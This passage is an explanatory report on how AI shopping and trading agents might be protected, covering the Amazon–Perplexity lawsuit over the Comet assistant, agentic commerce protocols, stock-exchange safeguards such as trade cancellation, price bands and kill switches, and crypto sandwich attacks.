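Amazon wants agents to identify themselves and wants the right to refuse them, two demands that a law could separate. Identification would let Amazon monitor agents and investigate fraud, while a right to refuse them would let it exclude competitors. Perplexity had a practical reason to resist both. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) says Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string (a line of text that identifies a browser to a website) that would have let Amazon recognise and block its assistant.

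### An injunction and its reversal

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. Amazon compares Perplexity to an intruder who uses code instead of a lockpick, according to excerpts from the complaint in *Amazon sues Perplexity for alleged violations of Computer Fraud & Abuse Act* (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, 2025).

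On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney issued a preliminary injunction that barred Comet's assistant from customers' password-protected Amazon accounts while the case continued. She found that Amazon would probably win because it hadn't authorised the access, even if its customers had, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). She relied on a 2016 decision against Power Ventures, a company that had kept accessing Facebook for its users after Facebook blocked it and told it to stop.

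Perplexity asked the court to make Amazon post a $1 billion bond in case the injunction turned out to be wrong. PPC Land's *Perplexity fights back* reports that the court refused because it couldn't estimate the losses from this one restriction. The injunction had little practical effect because the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals put it on hold within days.

On 4 August, the Ninth Circuit overturned the injunction. Its reasoning depended closely on how Comet works. The user's browser contacts Amazon's servers and Perplexity's servers don't, so the user is the one who "accesses" Amazon. The assistant can't violate the CFAA either, because the law applies to people and companies, and the assistant is a tool. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading could make ordinary users criminally liable for helping Perplexity. Courts generally interpret ambiguous criminal laws in the defendant's favour.

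The ruling doesn't require Amazon to admit anyone's agent. The judges limited it to the meaning of "access" in Comet's case and left open other claims, such as torts. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) reports that a footnote in the ruling confirms Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service for users. Eric Goldman, the law professor who runs the blog where the post appeared, comments there that this could expose users to legal claims. He sees no easy answer, because website owners need to fend off attacks but tend to claim more control than they need.

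The digital rights group EFF has warned that a broad reading of the CFAA would let companies cut off tools for comparing prices. A naive buyer may depend on such a tool to find the $70 machine.

### Amazon's new claims and the block on Muse

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the appeal, but on 10 September the court left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon then filed an amended complaint that relied more on contract law and accused Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*.

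Amazon had also started blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant, on 20 September. Muse users saw a pop-up warning that unauthorised agents violated the conditions users had accepted as Amazon customers. Amazon objected that Muse didn't identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details. Meta had said at Muse's launch that the agent could use stored passwords without seeing them. According to Constantin, Meta had refused Amazon's request to remove the store from Muse.

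Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity is continuing. At a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that a claim about tinkering by Perplexity's own employees might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). If employees used Comet on Amazon for work, Perplexity couldn't easily argue that only its customers had accessed the store. On 1 December, Eslinger's *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* reported that the judge had dismissed parts of the amended complaint but let the claims about iPhones and iPads proceed. These claims could be stronger if Comet's mobile version works differently. The Ninth Circuit's reasoning wouldn't protect an assistant whose provider's servers contacted Amazon directly.

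### Three ways to buy through an intermediary

Companies have also built shopping agents that rely on more cooperation from shops. The three designs below differ in who chooses the sellers, but in all of them the shop remains responsible for refunds.

Amazon began testing a feature called Buy for Me in April 2025. When Amazon doesn't stock a product, its app can show one from another company's website. If the customer taps a button, Amazon's agent fills in their address and card details on that website and places the order. The other company takes the payment, ships the product and handles returns. Amazon has said the test is free for those companies, but Amazon still benefits because customers start their search in its app.

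In January 2026, some independent shops complained that Amazon had listed their products without asking. A few had received orders for things they no longer sold. Amazon replied that shops could opt out, but a shop can't do that if it doesn't know it has been listed. An opt-out policy is also hard to reconcile with Amazon's position on Comet. In a statement about Perplexity, Amazon argued that outside apps should respect a company's decision on "whether or not to participate", as delivery apps do with restaurants.

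OpenAI and Stripe, a payments company, published the Agentic Commerce Protocol in September 2025. It lets a customer buy from a shop inside an assistant such as ChatGPT. The shop supplies a list of its products, and the assistant selects which to show. When the customer picks one, the assistant sends the order to the shop, which calculates the total, accepts or rejects the order and charges a payment token.

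OpenAI planned to charge shops a fee on each completed sale. It said that product results were unsponsored and that products with checkout in ChatGPT got no preference. But when several shops sold the same product, ChatGPT would consider whether each shop offered this checkout, along with factors such as price and availability, so a shop could improve its ranking by offering it. In March 2026, OpenAI scaled back its own checkout and let shops use theirs. By then it had also started testing ads in ChatGPT, which it said would be separate from the answers. The protocol doesn't stop an assistant from ranking shops by what they pay.

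Google announced the Universal Commerce Protocol in January 2026 with Shopify, Walmart, Target and other retail companies. A shop publishes a file listing the features it supports, such as discounts, checkout or order tracking. Any compatible assistant can read the file and place an order, so the shop doesn't need a separate connection for each assistant. Google uses the protocol in its own search and assistant products, where it decides which shops to show. It also announced a way for advertisers to offer shoppers special discounts in its AI search.

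| | Buy for Me | Agentic Commerce Protocol | Universal Commerce Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses which sellers to show | Amazon | The assistant's provider, from participating shops | Each assistant's provider, from participating shops |
| Who receives the buyer's payment | The outside shop | The shop | The shop |
| What the intermediary may earn | No commission in the test, by Amazon's account; more use of its app | A fee from shops, advertising or subscriptions | Depends on the assistant; Google sells advertising |
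| Who gives refunds | The outside shop | The shop | The shop |

A shared standard makes it easier for a buyer to change assistants, because a new assistant can reach the same shops. But neither protocol includes a refund guarantee like Amazon's A-to-z. A buyer whose assistant finds an unfamiliar shop has to rely on that shop, their card company or the law for a refund. The assistant's provider could offer its own guarantee, which would give it a reason to vet the shops the assistant recommends.

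### Evidence on losses and prices

No published study appears to have measured whether any of these three designs reduces buyers' losses or raises the prices they pay. Neither Amazon's claim that Comet makes worse purchases nor Perplexity's claim that it frees buyers from manipulation has been tested publicly. Researchers could test both by giving the same shopping requests to customers using Amazon's tools and customers using an outside agent, then comparing prices, returns and satisfaction.

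The best evidence on refund guarantees comes from human buyers. In *Reputation and Regulations* (2016), Xiang Hui, Maryam Saeedi and colleagues studied eBay's introduction of a guarantee that refunded buyers when an item didn't arrive or match its description. Sellers' quality improved and more low-quality sellers left. They estimated that the guarantee raised the combined benefit to buyers and sellers by 2.9%. This suggests that a marketplace can protect buyers without making sellers careless, as long as sellers bear the cost of bad sales. The guarantee also reduced the extra price that sellers with a reputation badge could charge, presumably because buyers needed the badge less.

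A marketplace may protect buyers from fraud and still raise prices. In a 2023 lawsuit, the FTC and a group of states alleged that Amazon filled its search results with irrelevant advertisements and punished sellers who offered lower prices elsewhere. Amazon denies breaking the law. If Amazon did punish those sellers, an agent would save less by comparing Amazon with other shops, because sellers would have raised their prices elsewhere to match.

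### Whether an agent paid by sellers can be loyal

A marketplace funded by sellers still needs buyers to come back. If it recommends counterfeits, it has to pay for refunds and may lose customers, so its interest in preventing these losses is close to the buyer's. Sellers' fees also cover vetting and customer service that many buyers wouldn't pay for separately.

They diverge when the buyer doesn't notice the loss. The buyer of the $99 machine may be satisfied with it, just as the participants in Project Deal rated their deals equally fair whichever model had represented them. A good reputation is therefore weak evidence that an intermediary finds good prices.

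Some legal scholars want to make such companies put their users first. Jack Balkin has argued that companies that collect people's data should owe those people duties like those of doctors and lawyers. Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog have proposed a duty of loyalty that would forbid companies to use people's data or design products in ways that conflict with their users' best interests. This duty would bar a shopping agent from recommending the $99 machine on the grounds that its seller paid more.

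Lina Khan and David Pozen object that a company's directors also owe duties to its shareholders. A company that earns its money from advertising would have to serve two groups with opposed interests, and courts might require only small changes that left its business model intact. Their objection applies strongly to a company like Amazon, which would have to give up some of its most profitable sales to be fully loyal to buyers.

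Regulators could instead ban the payments that create the conflict. In 2013, the UK stopped investment companies from paying commissions to the financial advisers who recommended their products. Advisers then had to charge clients directly, and some people with modest savings went without advice. A ban on commissions for shopping agents could have a similar effect. An agent that costs $60 a year and saves its user 3% pays for itself only if the user spends more than $2,000 a year through it. The EU's proposed rules would require disclosure, which keeps free agents available but leaves their users to judge the conflict themselves.

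A full duty of loyalty makes more sense for the company that supplies a shopping agent than for a store. Someone who delegates a purchase to software relies on it to choose for them, whereas nobody expects a supermarket to recommend a cheaper rival. Amazon would owe the duty when its agent buys from another shop on a customer's behalf, and Perplexity would owe it when Comet buys from Amazon.

An agent can also act against the interests of the user who chose it. In November 2026, two Comet users sued Perplexity, alleging that it collected the addresses of websites they visited after switching off tracking, according to CNA's *Perplexity AI's Comet browser snoops on users who shut off tracking feature*. No court has ruled on the allegation.

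Loyal agents would also need access to the stores where people shop. One compromise would require agents to identify themselves and let a store exclude them only for specific reasons, such as a security flaw or repeated fraud. Amazon could then block an agent for leaking passwords but not for ignoring its advertisements. Someone independent would have to check the reasons, because a store could describe almost any competitor as a security risk.

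## Stock exchanges: cancelled trades, trading halts and kill switches

A stock exchange can cancel a completed trade, stop a share from trading for a few minutes, and cut off a firm whose software has gone wrong. Programs have placed most US stock orders for years, so exchanges have long experience with software that loses money quickly. After a sudden crash in 2010, exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades. But in 2012, they let most of one firm's mistaken trades stand, and the firm lost over $460 million.

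### The crash of 6 May 2010

Share prices had already been falling that day, partly because of worries about Greece's finances. At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 index, worth about $4.1 billion. It had set its program to account for 9% of trading volume, with no limits on price or time. As other traders passed the contracts back and forth, volume rose and the program sold faster. It finished in about 20 minutes. An earlier sale of the same number of contracts, using programs that did take price and time into account, had taken more than five hours. Economists still disagree about how much of the crash this program caused.

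Mary Schapiro, then chair of the US stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), described the crash in *Testimony Concerning the Severe Market Disruption on May 6, 2010*. The Dow Jones index was down about 3.9% at 2:42 p.m. and 9.2% five minutes later. It then recovered most of the sudden drop and closed down 3.2%. Procter & Gamble shares fell about 37%, and another stock that had opened above $40 traded at a penny.

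Some shares sold for a penny without anyone deciding they were worth that little. Many investors had tried to limit their losses with stop-loss orders, which tell a broker to sell if the price falls to a certain level. Once the price reached that level, each became a market order, which accepts the best price available, however bad. Many of the usual buyers had withdrawn, and the only offers left to buy some shares were one-penny placeholders that professional traders never expected anyone to accept. Schapiro thought a person would probably have stopped these sales, but the automated systems followed their code.

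In their joint report, staff of the SEC and the futures regulator, the CFTC, counted over 20,000 trades at prices more than 60% away from the securities' values moments earlier. After the market closed, exchange officials agreed to cancel trades made between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m. at prices at least 60% away from the last price at or before 2:40. They cancelled 20,761 trades in 326 securities, according to Bloomberg Law's *Clearly Erroneous Trades, Circuit Breakers, and Related Developments*. Initial figures from the SEC (2010) show that 227 of the 326 were exchange-traded funds, baskets of assets that trade like a single share.

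### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a US broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares, had to update its software for a new New York Stock Exchange program that began on 1 August 2012. Knight's order router, which split large "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders, ran on eight servers. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a technician failed to copy the new code to one of them, and nobody checked the work.

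The eighth server still contained Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares it traded so it would stop when an order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program without testing whether Power Peg still worked. The 2012 update reused the signal that had switched Power Peg on.

From about 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent Knight staff 97 emails citing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. When the market opened at 9:30, orders carrying the reused signal reached the eighth server, which kept sending child orders after it had filled the parent orders. Staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the other seven servers, but this switched Power Peg on there too.

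In about 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It accidentally bought about $3.5 billion of some shares and sold about $3.15 billion of others that it didn't own. It lost more than $460 million.

Knight's software couldn't detect that it had finished its task. It didn't have circular preferences, and nobody had to deceive it. An AI agent could make the same kind of mistake if it lost its record of completed purchases and kept placing the same order.

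Under rules that regulators had approved after the 2010 crash, exchanges cancelled trades in only six of the stocks, those whose prices had moved by at least 30%.

### From discretion to fixed thresholds

In 2010 traders didn't learn about the 60% cut-off until after the market had closed. Suppose a share traded at $40 just before the crash. A trader buys 100 shares at $10 during the crash and sells them at $38 ten minutes later, for an apparent profit of $2,800. The exchanges cancel the purchase because its price was 75% away from $40, but the sale stands because its price was only 5% away. The trader has now sold 100 shares it doesn't have. If it buys them the next morning at $41, it loses $300.

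Traders who fear this outcome may stop buying in a crash, when the market most needs buyers. The joint report found that uncertainty about cancellations could make firms less willing to trade, and many firms complained that the process on 6 May had not been transparent.

The SEC approved a trial of numerical thresholds for cancelling clearly erroneous trades on 10 September 2010, according to FINRA (2022). FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, oversees US brokers under the SEC's supervision. The trial set uniform standards for errors affecting at least 20 securities and gave FINRA less discretion to depart from the thresholds, according to FindKnowDo's *FINRA Proposes to Finalize Clearly Erroneous Transactions Rule*. FINRA made its version permanent in October 2022 and expected the exchanges to adopt essentially identical rules.

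FINRA's *11892. Clearly Erroneous Transactions in Exchange-Listed Securities* covers trades in listed shares that take place away from an exchange. It compares the price of a trade with a reference price, usually the last sale before it:

| Reference price or event | Regular hours, for stocks without price bands | Outside regular hours |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $25 | 10% | 20% |
| Over $25, up to $50 | 5% | 10% |
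| Over $50 | 3% | 6% |
| Error affecting 5 to 19 securities within five minutes | 10% | 10% |
| Error affecting 20 or more securities within five minutes | 30% | 30% |

Suppose a share last sold for $40 and an agent buys 100 shares at 7 p.m. The threshold for cancelling the trade is a price 10%, or $4, above the last sale. If the agent pays $43.99 a share, the trade stands and the agent has overpaid by $399. If it pays $44.00, FINRA can cancel the trade, which would save the agent $400. A FINRA officer may also consider other facts, such as whether the company had just announced a takeover, which might make $44 a reasonable price.

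FINRA normally acts within 30 minutes of learning about the trade or, in extraordinary circumstances, by the start of trading the next day. A trader who loses from the decision can usually appeal, unless FINRA made it jointly with an exchange. This process is much faster than a card dispute or a lawsuit, and nobody has to prove fraud or show why the agent overpaid.

Like a spending cap, a fixed threshold lets an exploiter work out how much it can safely take. A counterparty that knows the rule can sell at $43.99, just inside the limit.

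The 30% threshold meant that most of Knight's trades stood. According to the SEC, Knight's trading contributed to price moves of more than 5% in 75 stocks, and 37 of those moved by more than 10%. Many of those trades might have qualified for cancellation if the error in each stock had happened on its own. These rules give a firm less protection in a larger accident because cancelling millions of trades would disrupt many more people.

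Most trades during regular hours are no longer open to this kind of review. Since October 2022, FINRA has generally reviewed them only if the stock had no price bands, the bands weren't available, or something went wrong with the bands or a trading halt. A broker whose own technical fault caused a trade outside the bands can still have the trade cancelled, but must certify that the fault was genuine.

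### Price bands and market-wide halts

A price band stops an extreme trade before it happens. Exchanges proposed the current system, known as Limit Up-Limit Down, in 2011, and the SEC first approved it as a trial in 2012. The LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) explains how it works. For a large company's share that has been trading around $25:

1. Two data processors average the prices of the last five minutes' trades. The average, $25, becomes the reference price.
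2. They set a band 5% either side of it, from $23.75 to $26.25. Most smaller companies' shares get a band of 10%, and shares priced at $3 or less get wider ones.
3. Exchanges prevent trades outside the band.
4. If the lowest price that any seller will accept falls to $23.75, the share enters a limit state for up to 15 seconds. Buyers can still trade at $23.75.
5. If buyers take those shares or the sellers withdraw within 15 seconds, normal trading continues.
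6. Otherwise, the exchange that lists the share stops trading in it everywhere for five minutes and then normally reopens it with an auction.

The same steps apply in reverse if buyers push the price up to $26.25. The data processors recalculate the average as new trades come in, but move the band only if the average has changed by at least 1%, and at most once every 30 seconds.

The bands mainly limit how fast a price can move. A $25 share that falls steadily by 4% every five minutes stays within 5% of its recent average, but after an hour it costs about $15.30. An agent selling a large holding could push the price down this far without triggering a pause.

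In 2025, US shares and funds entered a limit state 97,195 times, and trading paused 10,763 times, or about 43 times a day. The LULD Plan Operating Committee calculates that 11.1% of limit states led to a pause, so most ended within 15 seconds. Pauses rose 22.5% from 2024. About 65% of pauses were in smaller companies' shares priced at $3 or more, which made up 41% of the securities. The committee saw no need to change the price bands, but it relied on counts of these events, which can't show whether pauses helped investors.

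Market-wide circuit breakers halt all US share trading when the S&P 500 falls too far below its previous close. If the index closed at 5,000, a fall of 7%, to 4,650, stops trading for 15 minutes. After trading resumes, a fall of 13%, to 4,350, stops it for another 15 minutes. Neither level causes a halt after 3:25 p.m. A fall of 20%, to 4,000, at any time closes the market for the rest of the day.

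In 2010 the first level of trading halt required a 10% fall in the Dow, so that day's 9.2% fall didn't trigger it. The S&P 500 fell more than 8% that afternoon, which would trigger a halt today.

### Whether halts calm prices

A trading pause should help when prices fall because buyers are briefly missing. On 6 May 2010, an automatic rule stopped trading in S&P 500 futures for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed and soon started to recover. But many individual shares kept falling for several more minutes, and the futures might have recovered without the pause.

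Studies that compare halts with similar periods of uninterrupted trading offer less evidence that halts calm prices. Charles Lee, Mark Ready and Paul Seguin, in *Volume, Volatility, and New York Stock Exchange Trading Halts* (1994), matched halts with periods when share prices had moved by similar amounts but trading had continued. On the first full day after a halt, volume was 230% higher than in the comparison group and volatility was 50% to 115% higher. Those halts often followed company news and lasted much longer than five minutes, so the results may not apply to modern pauses.

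Nikolaus Hautsch and Akos Horvath studied the newer pauses on Nasdaq in *How Effective Are Trading Pauses?* (2019). They found that pauses helped prices reflect new information, but that volatility and the gap between buying and selling prices increased afterwards.

A halt can also cause the fall it is meant to prevent, because traders who expect one may rush to sell before it starts and push the price down to the level that triggers it. Economists call this the magnet effect. In *The Magnet Effect of Price Limits* (2003), David Cho and colleagues looked for it on the Taiwan Stock Exchange, which limited how far each share's price could move in a day. They found that prices accelerated as they approached the upper limit, but the evidence that they did so near the lower limit was weak.

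China's stock market seems to have shown a magnet effect in January 2016, though there is no comparison group. A new circuit breaker paused trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market after a 7% fall. On 7 January the market hit both limits within half an hour of opening, and regulators suspended the circuit breaker that night. The limits were so close together that sellers had good reason to hurry when trading resumed after the pause.

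The wider gaps between the US limits may work better. The 7% limit stopped trading on four days in March 2020, and the market never fell as far as the next limit, 13%. A working group of exchanges and other firms concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. But the exchanges were assessing their own system, and nobody can observe what would have happened without the halts.

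Many trading pauses at once can make prices harder to judge. On 24 August 2015, there were nearly 1,300 pauses in 471 shares and exchange-traded funds. Some funds traded far below the value of the shares they held, partly because traders couldn't reliably value a fund when trading in those shares had stopped.

A pause gives a naive agent's principal time to step in. If a person gets an alert and changes a market sell order to one with a minimum price, a five-minute pause could prevent a large loss. An agent that resubmits the same order benefits only if more buyers have arrived.

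### Broker limits and kill switches

The market access rule, SEC Rule 15c3-5, makes brokers responsible for checking orders before sending them to an exchange. The SEC adopted it in November 2010, partly because of the danger of erroneous orders, and it was already in force when Knight's software failed. A broker's systems must block any order that would take the customer or the broker over a preset financial limit, has an unreasonable price or size, or appears to be a duplicate. The broker's chief executive must certify every year that its controls comply with the rule.

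These checks also apply to an AI agent's orders if it trades through a broker. The broker's software can refuse an order that exceeds the limits, so the developer doesn't have to teach the agent to respect them.

Knight had some limits, but its software didn't enforce them. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but orders continued after Knight exceeded it. Knight's unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million per second that morning, so an automatic block might have stopped the error almost immediately. Senior staff could see the positions growing on a monitoring screen, but the screen didn't show the limits. Knight also had no clear procedure for disconnecting a faulty system.

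Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, the first the SEC (2013) brought under the rule. Its trading losses were about 38 times as large, so they gave brokers a much stronger reason to test their software.

A kill switch cancels all of a firm's open orders and blocks new ones. The firm can trigger it, and so can an exchange if the firm passes a limit or can't respond. US exchanges began offering more of these controls after Knight's losses. Since 2018, EU rules have required firms that use trading algorithms to be able to cancel all their unfilled orders at once.

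A kill switch can't undo completed trades. If Knight had used one after a minute, it might still have lost around $10 million, based on its average rate of loss. Stopping a program can also interrupt a plan partway, such as after it buys one stock but before it sells another to offset the risk. If the limits are too strict, a kill switch could disconnect honest traders on a volatile day and leave fewer buyers in the market.

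The market access rule also protects brokers better than it protects their customers. An agent investing $1 million for a customer could lose much of it on poor trades while staying within every limit.

Price bands and trade cancellations wouldn't stop the $3 money pump, because the agent's swaps all take place close to the market price. A check for repeated orders or a limit on total losses could stop the cycle. The rule requires brokers to check for duplicate orders, but not to protect customers from a series of small, deliberate losses.

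### Who should pay for a mistake

The moral-hazard argument against cancelling trades is that firms will test their software less if exchanges reverse the losses it causes. A faulty program sometimes makes money by accident, and nobody asks to cancel those trades. A firm that could keep these gains and have its losses reversed would have little reason to fix the program.

Knight's history only partly supports this argument. In October 2011, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data in live trading. Knight made several changes to that desk's system and added a checklist item, but according to the SEC, it didn't broadly consider whether other systems could send erroneous orders. Omohundro expected outside pressure to produce narrow repairs of this kind.

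After its much larger loss in 2012, Knight had little time left to learn as an independent company. It needed a $400 million rescue from investors and merged with a rival, GETCO, in July 2013. Other brokers could still learn from its failure that they should test code and enforce limits, but the case did not push them to make their software's preferences more consistent.

Cancellation would also have harmed people who had traded with Knight in good faith. Suppose a pension fund sold Knight 10,000 shares at 4% above the earlier price and used the money to buy shares in another company. The fund had no way to know that Knight's order was a mistake. If an exchange cancelled the first sale that evening, the fund would own both sets of shares and owe money it had already spent. The case for cancellation is stronger when a share sells for one penny, because the buyer could hardly believe that the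 seller intended that price.

Supporters of cancellation reply that letting every error stand can hurt people who had nothing to do with the mistake. The SEC found that Knight's trades gave some investors worse prices and others better ones. A false price can also trigger stop-loss orders, which push the price further. If the losses bankrupt a broker before it pays for its trades, the clearing house that stands between buyers and sellers may have to cover part of the cost, along with its member firms.

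A futures exchange run by CME Group can adjust the price of an erroneous trade instead of cancelling it, so the other side keeps its position. The firm that caused the error may also have to compensate traders who lost money because of the adjustment or cancellation. These rules limit the damage from absurd prices but still give firms a reason to avoid mistakes. They seem a better model for AI agents than free cancellation, provided somebody can identify who made the error and make them pay.

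### Overnight trading

Exchanges planned to extend these safeguards to overnight trading on 6 December 2026, when Nasdaq and NYSE Arca were due to begin trading 23 hours a day, five days a week. Four smaller platforms already offered overnight trading. It made up about 0.9% of all US share volume but had grown 359% in a year, according to Mondaq's *23x5 Trading Comes To US Exchanges* (2026).

The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) sets temporary price bands between 9 p.m. and 4 a.m. The exchange that lists each share bases the band on the official closing price and the price of the last standard-sized trade as of 7:45 p.m. The lower limit is generally 20% below the lower price, and the upper limit is 20% above the higher one. If a share closed at $40 and traded at $42 at 7:45, the band would run from $32 to $50.40. During the day, the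 band for a large company's share trading at $40 is only $38 to $42.

The overnight band doesn't move with new trades, and reaching it doesn't automatically pause trading. The listing exchange can stop trading in the share if necessary, and trading then can't resume until the overnight session ends. The exchanges will use data from the first phase to propose permanent rules.

Price protection is weakest overnight, when an agent can trade but its principal is asleep and least likely to notice a mistake. Overnight sessions generally accept only limit orders, which state the worst price the trader will accept, according to National Law Review's *23/5 Trading Begins Sunday* (2026). This reduces the danger because a stop-loss order like those of May 2010 couldn't sell at whatever price was available, though the agent still has to choose a sensible limit. FINRA's cancellation thresholds outside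 regular hours are also narrower than the overnight bands, so a trade at $48 could be inside the band and still qualify for review.

### What these safeguards depend on

A stock exchange controls the trades on its own market. In the US, 17 exchanges and FINRA also run the price-band system together, so a program can't get around a pause by sending its order to another exchange. Every order reaches an exchange through an identified member. Mondaq's *NYSE And Nasdaq Move To 23-Hour Trading Day* (2026) notes that even overnight, only member brokers can trade directly. Shares of the same type are interchangeable and their recent prices are public, so exchanges can agree on a reference price.

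| Safeguard | Central operator | Identified members | Common reference price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancelling trades | Needed to reverse the records | Needed to notify both sides and recover money or shares | Needed to define an error |
| Price bands | Needed to block trades on every exchange | Not essential | Needed to set the band |
| Market-wide halts | Needed to stop all trading together | Not essential | Uses an index |
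| Broker limits | Not essential | Needed so that someone is responsible | Needed only for price checks |
| Kill switches | Needed unless the firm or broker stops its own orders | Needed to know whose orders to cancel | Not essential |

Broker limits and kill switches would be the easiest of these safeguards to use in other markets. A shopping agent's provider or wallet could limit the agent's total spending and disconnect it if it placed the same order repeatedly. Neither safeguard would require information about the right price for anything.

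Price bands would work for some ordinary goods. If dozens of shops sold the same new coffee machine for around $70, a marketplace could ask for confirmation before an agent paid $99. But used and custom-made goods seldom have a reliable reference price. The broken folding bike in Project Deal sold at two very different prices, and no identical bike had sold recently to show which price was the mistake.

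## Crypto markets: trading agents without refunds

A stock exchange can cancel a trade because it keeps the records and knows which member placed each order. Most trading on a blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers maintain together, has no such operator. Anyone can open a wallet, trade and create new tokens without giving a name. Such a market is called permissionless because traders don't need approval to start, which also means that nobody can keep an exploiter out for long.

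Crypto payments can rarely be reversed. The owner of a wallet authorises each transaction with a private key, and once the network has added the transaction to the ledger, no bank can undo it. There are a few exceptions. The company that issues USDC, a token worth one dollar, can freeze tokens. In 2016 most users of the Ethereum blockchain adopted new software to return about 3.6 million ether (ETH, Ethereum's currency) to investors after an attacker drained a fund called The DAO. But an agent that pays the wrong person can usually get the money back only if that person returns it.

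Pending orders are often public too. On Ethereum, a new transaction normally waits in a public queue, the mempool, until a validator adds it to the ledger. Validators are computers that take turns proposing a block of transactions, one every 12 seconds. Anyone can read the queue and pay to have their own trades placed just before or after someone else's. The profit from choosing the order of transactions is called maximal extractable value, or MEV.

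### A sandwich attack, worked through

Many crypto trades go through a pool, a program that holds two tokens and sets the price by formula. Suppose a pool holds 1,000 ETH and 2,000,000 USDC, and keeps the product of the two amounts constant. ETH starts at $2,000. A buyer who adds 100,000 USDC raises the pool's USDC to 2,100,000, so its ETH has to fall to 952.38, and the buyer receives 47.62 ETH.

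An attacker who sees the order in the queue can buy first and sell straight afterwards, with the buyer's trade sandwiched in between. Ignoring fees, the trades work out like this:

| Trade | USDC in the pool | ETH in the pool | What the trader receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker spends 50,000 USDC | 2,050,000 | 975.61 | 24.39 ETH |
| Buyer spends 100,000 USDC | 2,150,000 | 930.23 | 45.38 ETH |
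| Attacker sells 24.39 ETH | 2,095,068 | 954.62 | 54,932 USDC |

The attacker gains about 4,930 USDC. The buyer gets 2.24 ETH less than before, which is worth almost as much at the final price.

The usual defence is a slippage limit, the largest shortfall the buyer will accept. With a limit of 1%, the order fails unless it brings in at least 47.14 ETH, so this attack earns nothing. But the limit is visible in the public order, and an attacker who reads it can spend about 10,320 USDC instead of 50,000. The buyer then receives exactly 47.14 ETH, and the attacker gains about 1,050 USDC. The limit still cuts the buyer's loss by almost four-fifths. A tighter limit would cut it further, but the order would then fail more often when the price moved for reasons unrelated to an attack.

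This buyer loses money because it announces a large purchase in advance, not because its preferences are flawed. A perfectly coherent agent that used the same queue with the same limit would lose the same amount.

*The Marginal Effects of Ethereum Network MEV Transaction Re-Ordering* (2025) describes a sandwich attack on 10 May 2025. A trader spent 0.83 ETH on a token called RATO and received about 157 million tokens instead of 167 million, while the attacker made roughly $130. In the paper's data, sandwich attacks averaged more than 4,400 a day between October 2022 and September 2024.

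### Private order routes

Traders can avoid the public queue by sending their orders directly to builders, the companies that assemble most of Ethereum's blocks. *Sandwiched and Silent* (Mancino and Rezzoli, 2025) found that the share of Ethereum transactions skipping the public queue rose from 31.8% in November 2024 to 50.1% in February 2025.

These private routes seem to help a great deal. Mancino and Rezzoli confirmed 123,030 public and 3,126 private victims of sandwich attacks in November and December 2024. Based on their counts of token swaps, that is about 1 in 30 public swaps and 1 in 2,800 private ones. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of private routes, because professional traders also use them and are harder to exploit. The study's figures for private attacks are also minimums, but the rate would be only about 1 in 440 even if every private trade labelled as a victim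 in the underlying data really was one.

Victims who used private routes still lost about $409,000 in those two months, with a median loss of $27. One reason is that some private routes reveal orders to outsiders through auctions, in which traders bid for the right to trade immediately after a customer. A large purchase can push the price in one pool above the price elsewhere, and a trader who evens out the difference makes a profit without harming the customer. The customer receives part of the winning bid as a rebate. The auctions reject bids that would harm the customer, but a bidder who has seen the order may be able to attack it by another route.

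Heimbach, Solmaz and colleagues (2026), in *No Place to Hide*, looked for sandwich attacks on protected orders between July 2023 and June 2026. On Ethereum, 63% of the victims appeared in data from at least one auction, though this overlap doesn't prove that the attackers got their information from the auctions. The auction service MEV-Share hid the details of each order behind a scrambled identifier, while another, MEVBlocker, mixed real orders with decoys. A trader who followed both could scramble MEVBlocker's identifiers and look for matches in MEV-Share's list to work out which orders were real. A third service, Blink, showed complete orders to traders it had approved, so its customers had to trust those traders.

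Private orders can also leak by accident. The network sometimes discards a block that arrives too late, and by then anyone can read the private orders inside it. Attackers sandwiched 2,875 such transactions in later blocks.

Other blockchains protect orders in different ways, with very different results:

| Blockchain | Protection | Sandwich attacks on protected orders | Attackers' profit after fees |
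|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | Private routes | 30,607, plus 2,576 after discarded blocks | About $255,000, plus at least $172,000 |
| Solana | Only validators due to add the next blocks see an order | 28.0 million | $345 million |
| Tron | Public queue, first come, first served | 38,567 | About $643,000 |
| Base | One operator receives and orders all transactions | 1,889 | About $2,400 |
| Arbitrum | One operator, as on Base | None found | None found |
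| Monad (from November 2025) | Similar to Solana | None found | None found |

These counts mostly cover bots that attacked at least 100 times, so they leave out occasional attackers. They may also include some innocent trades, because a bot can buy before a customer and sell afterwards without seeing the customer's order.

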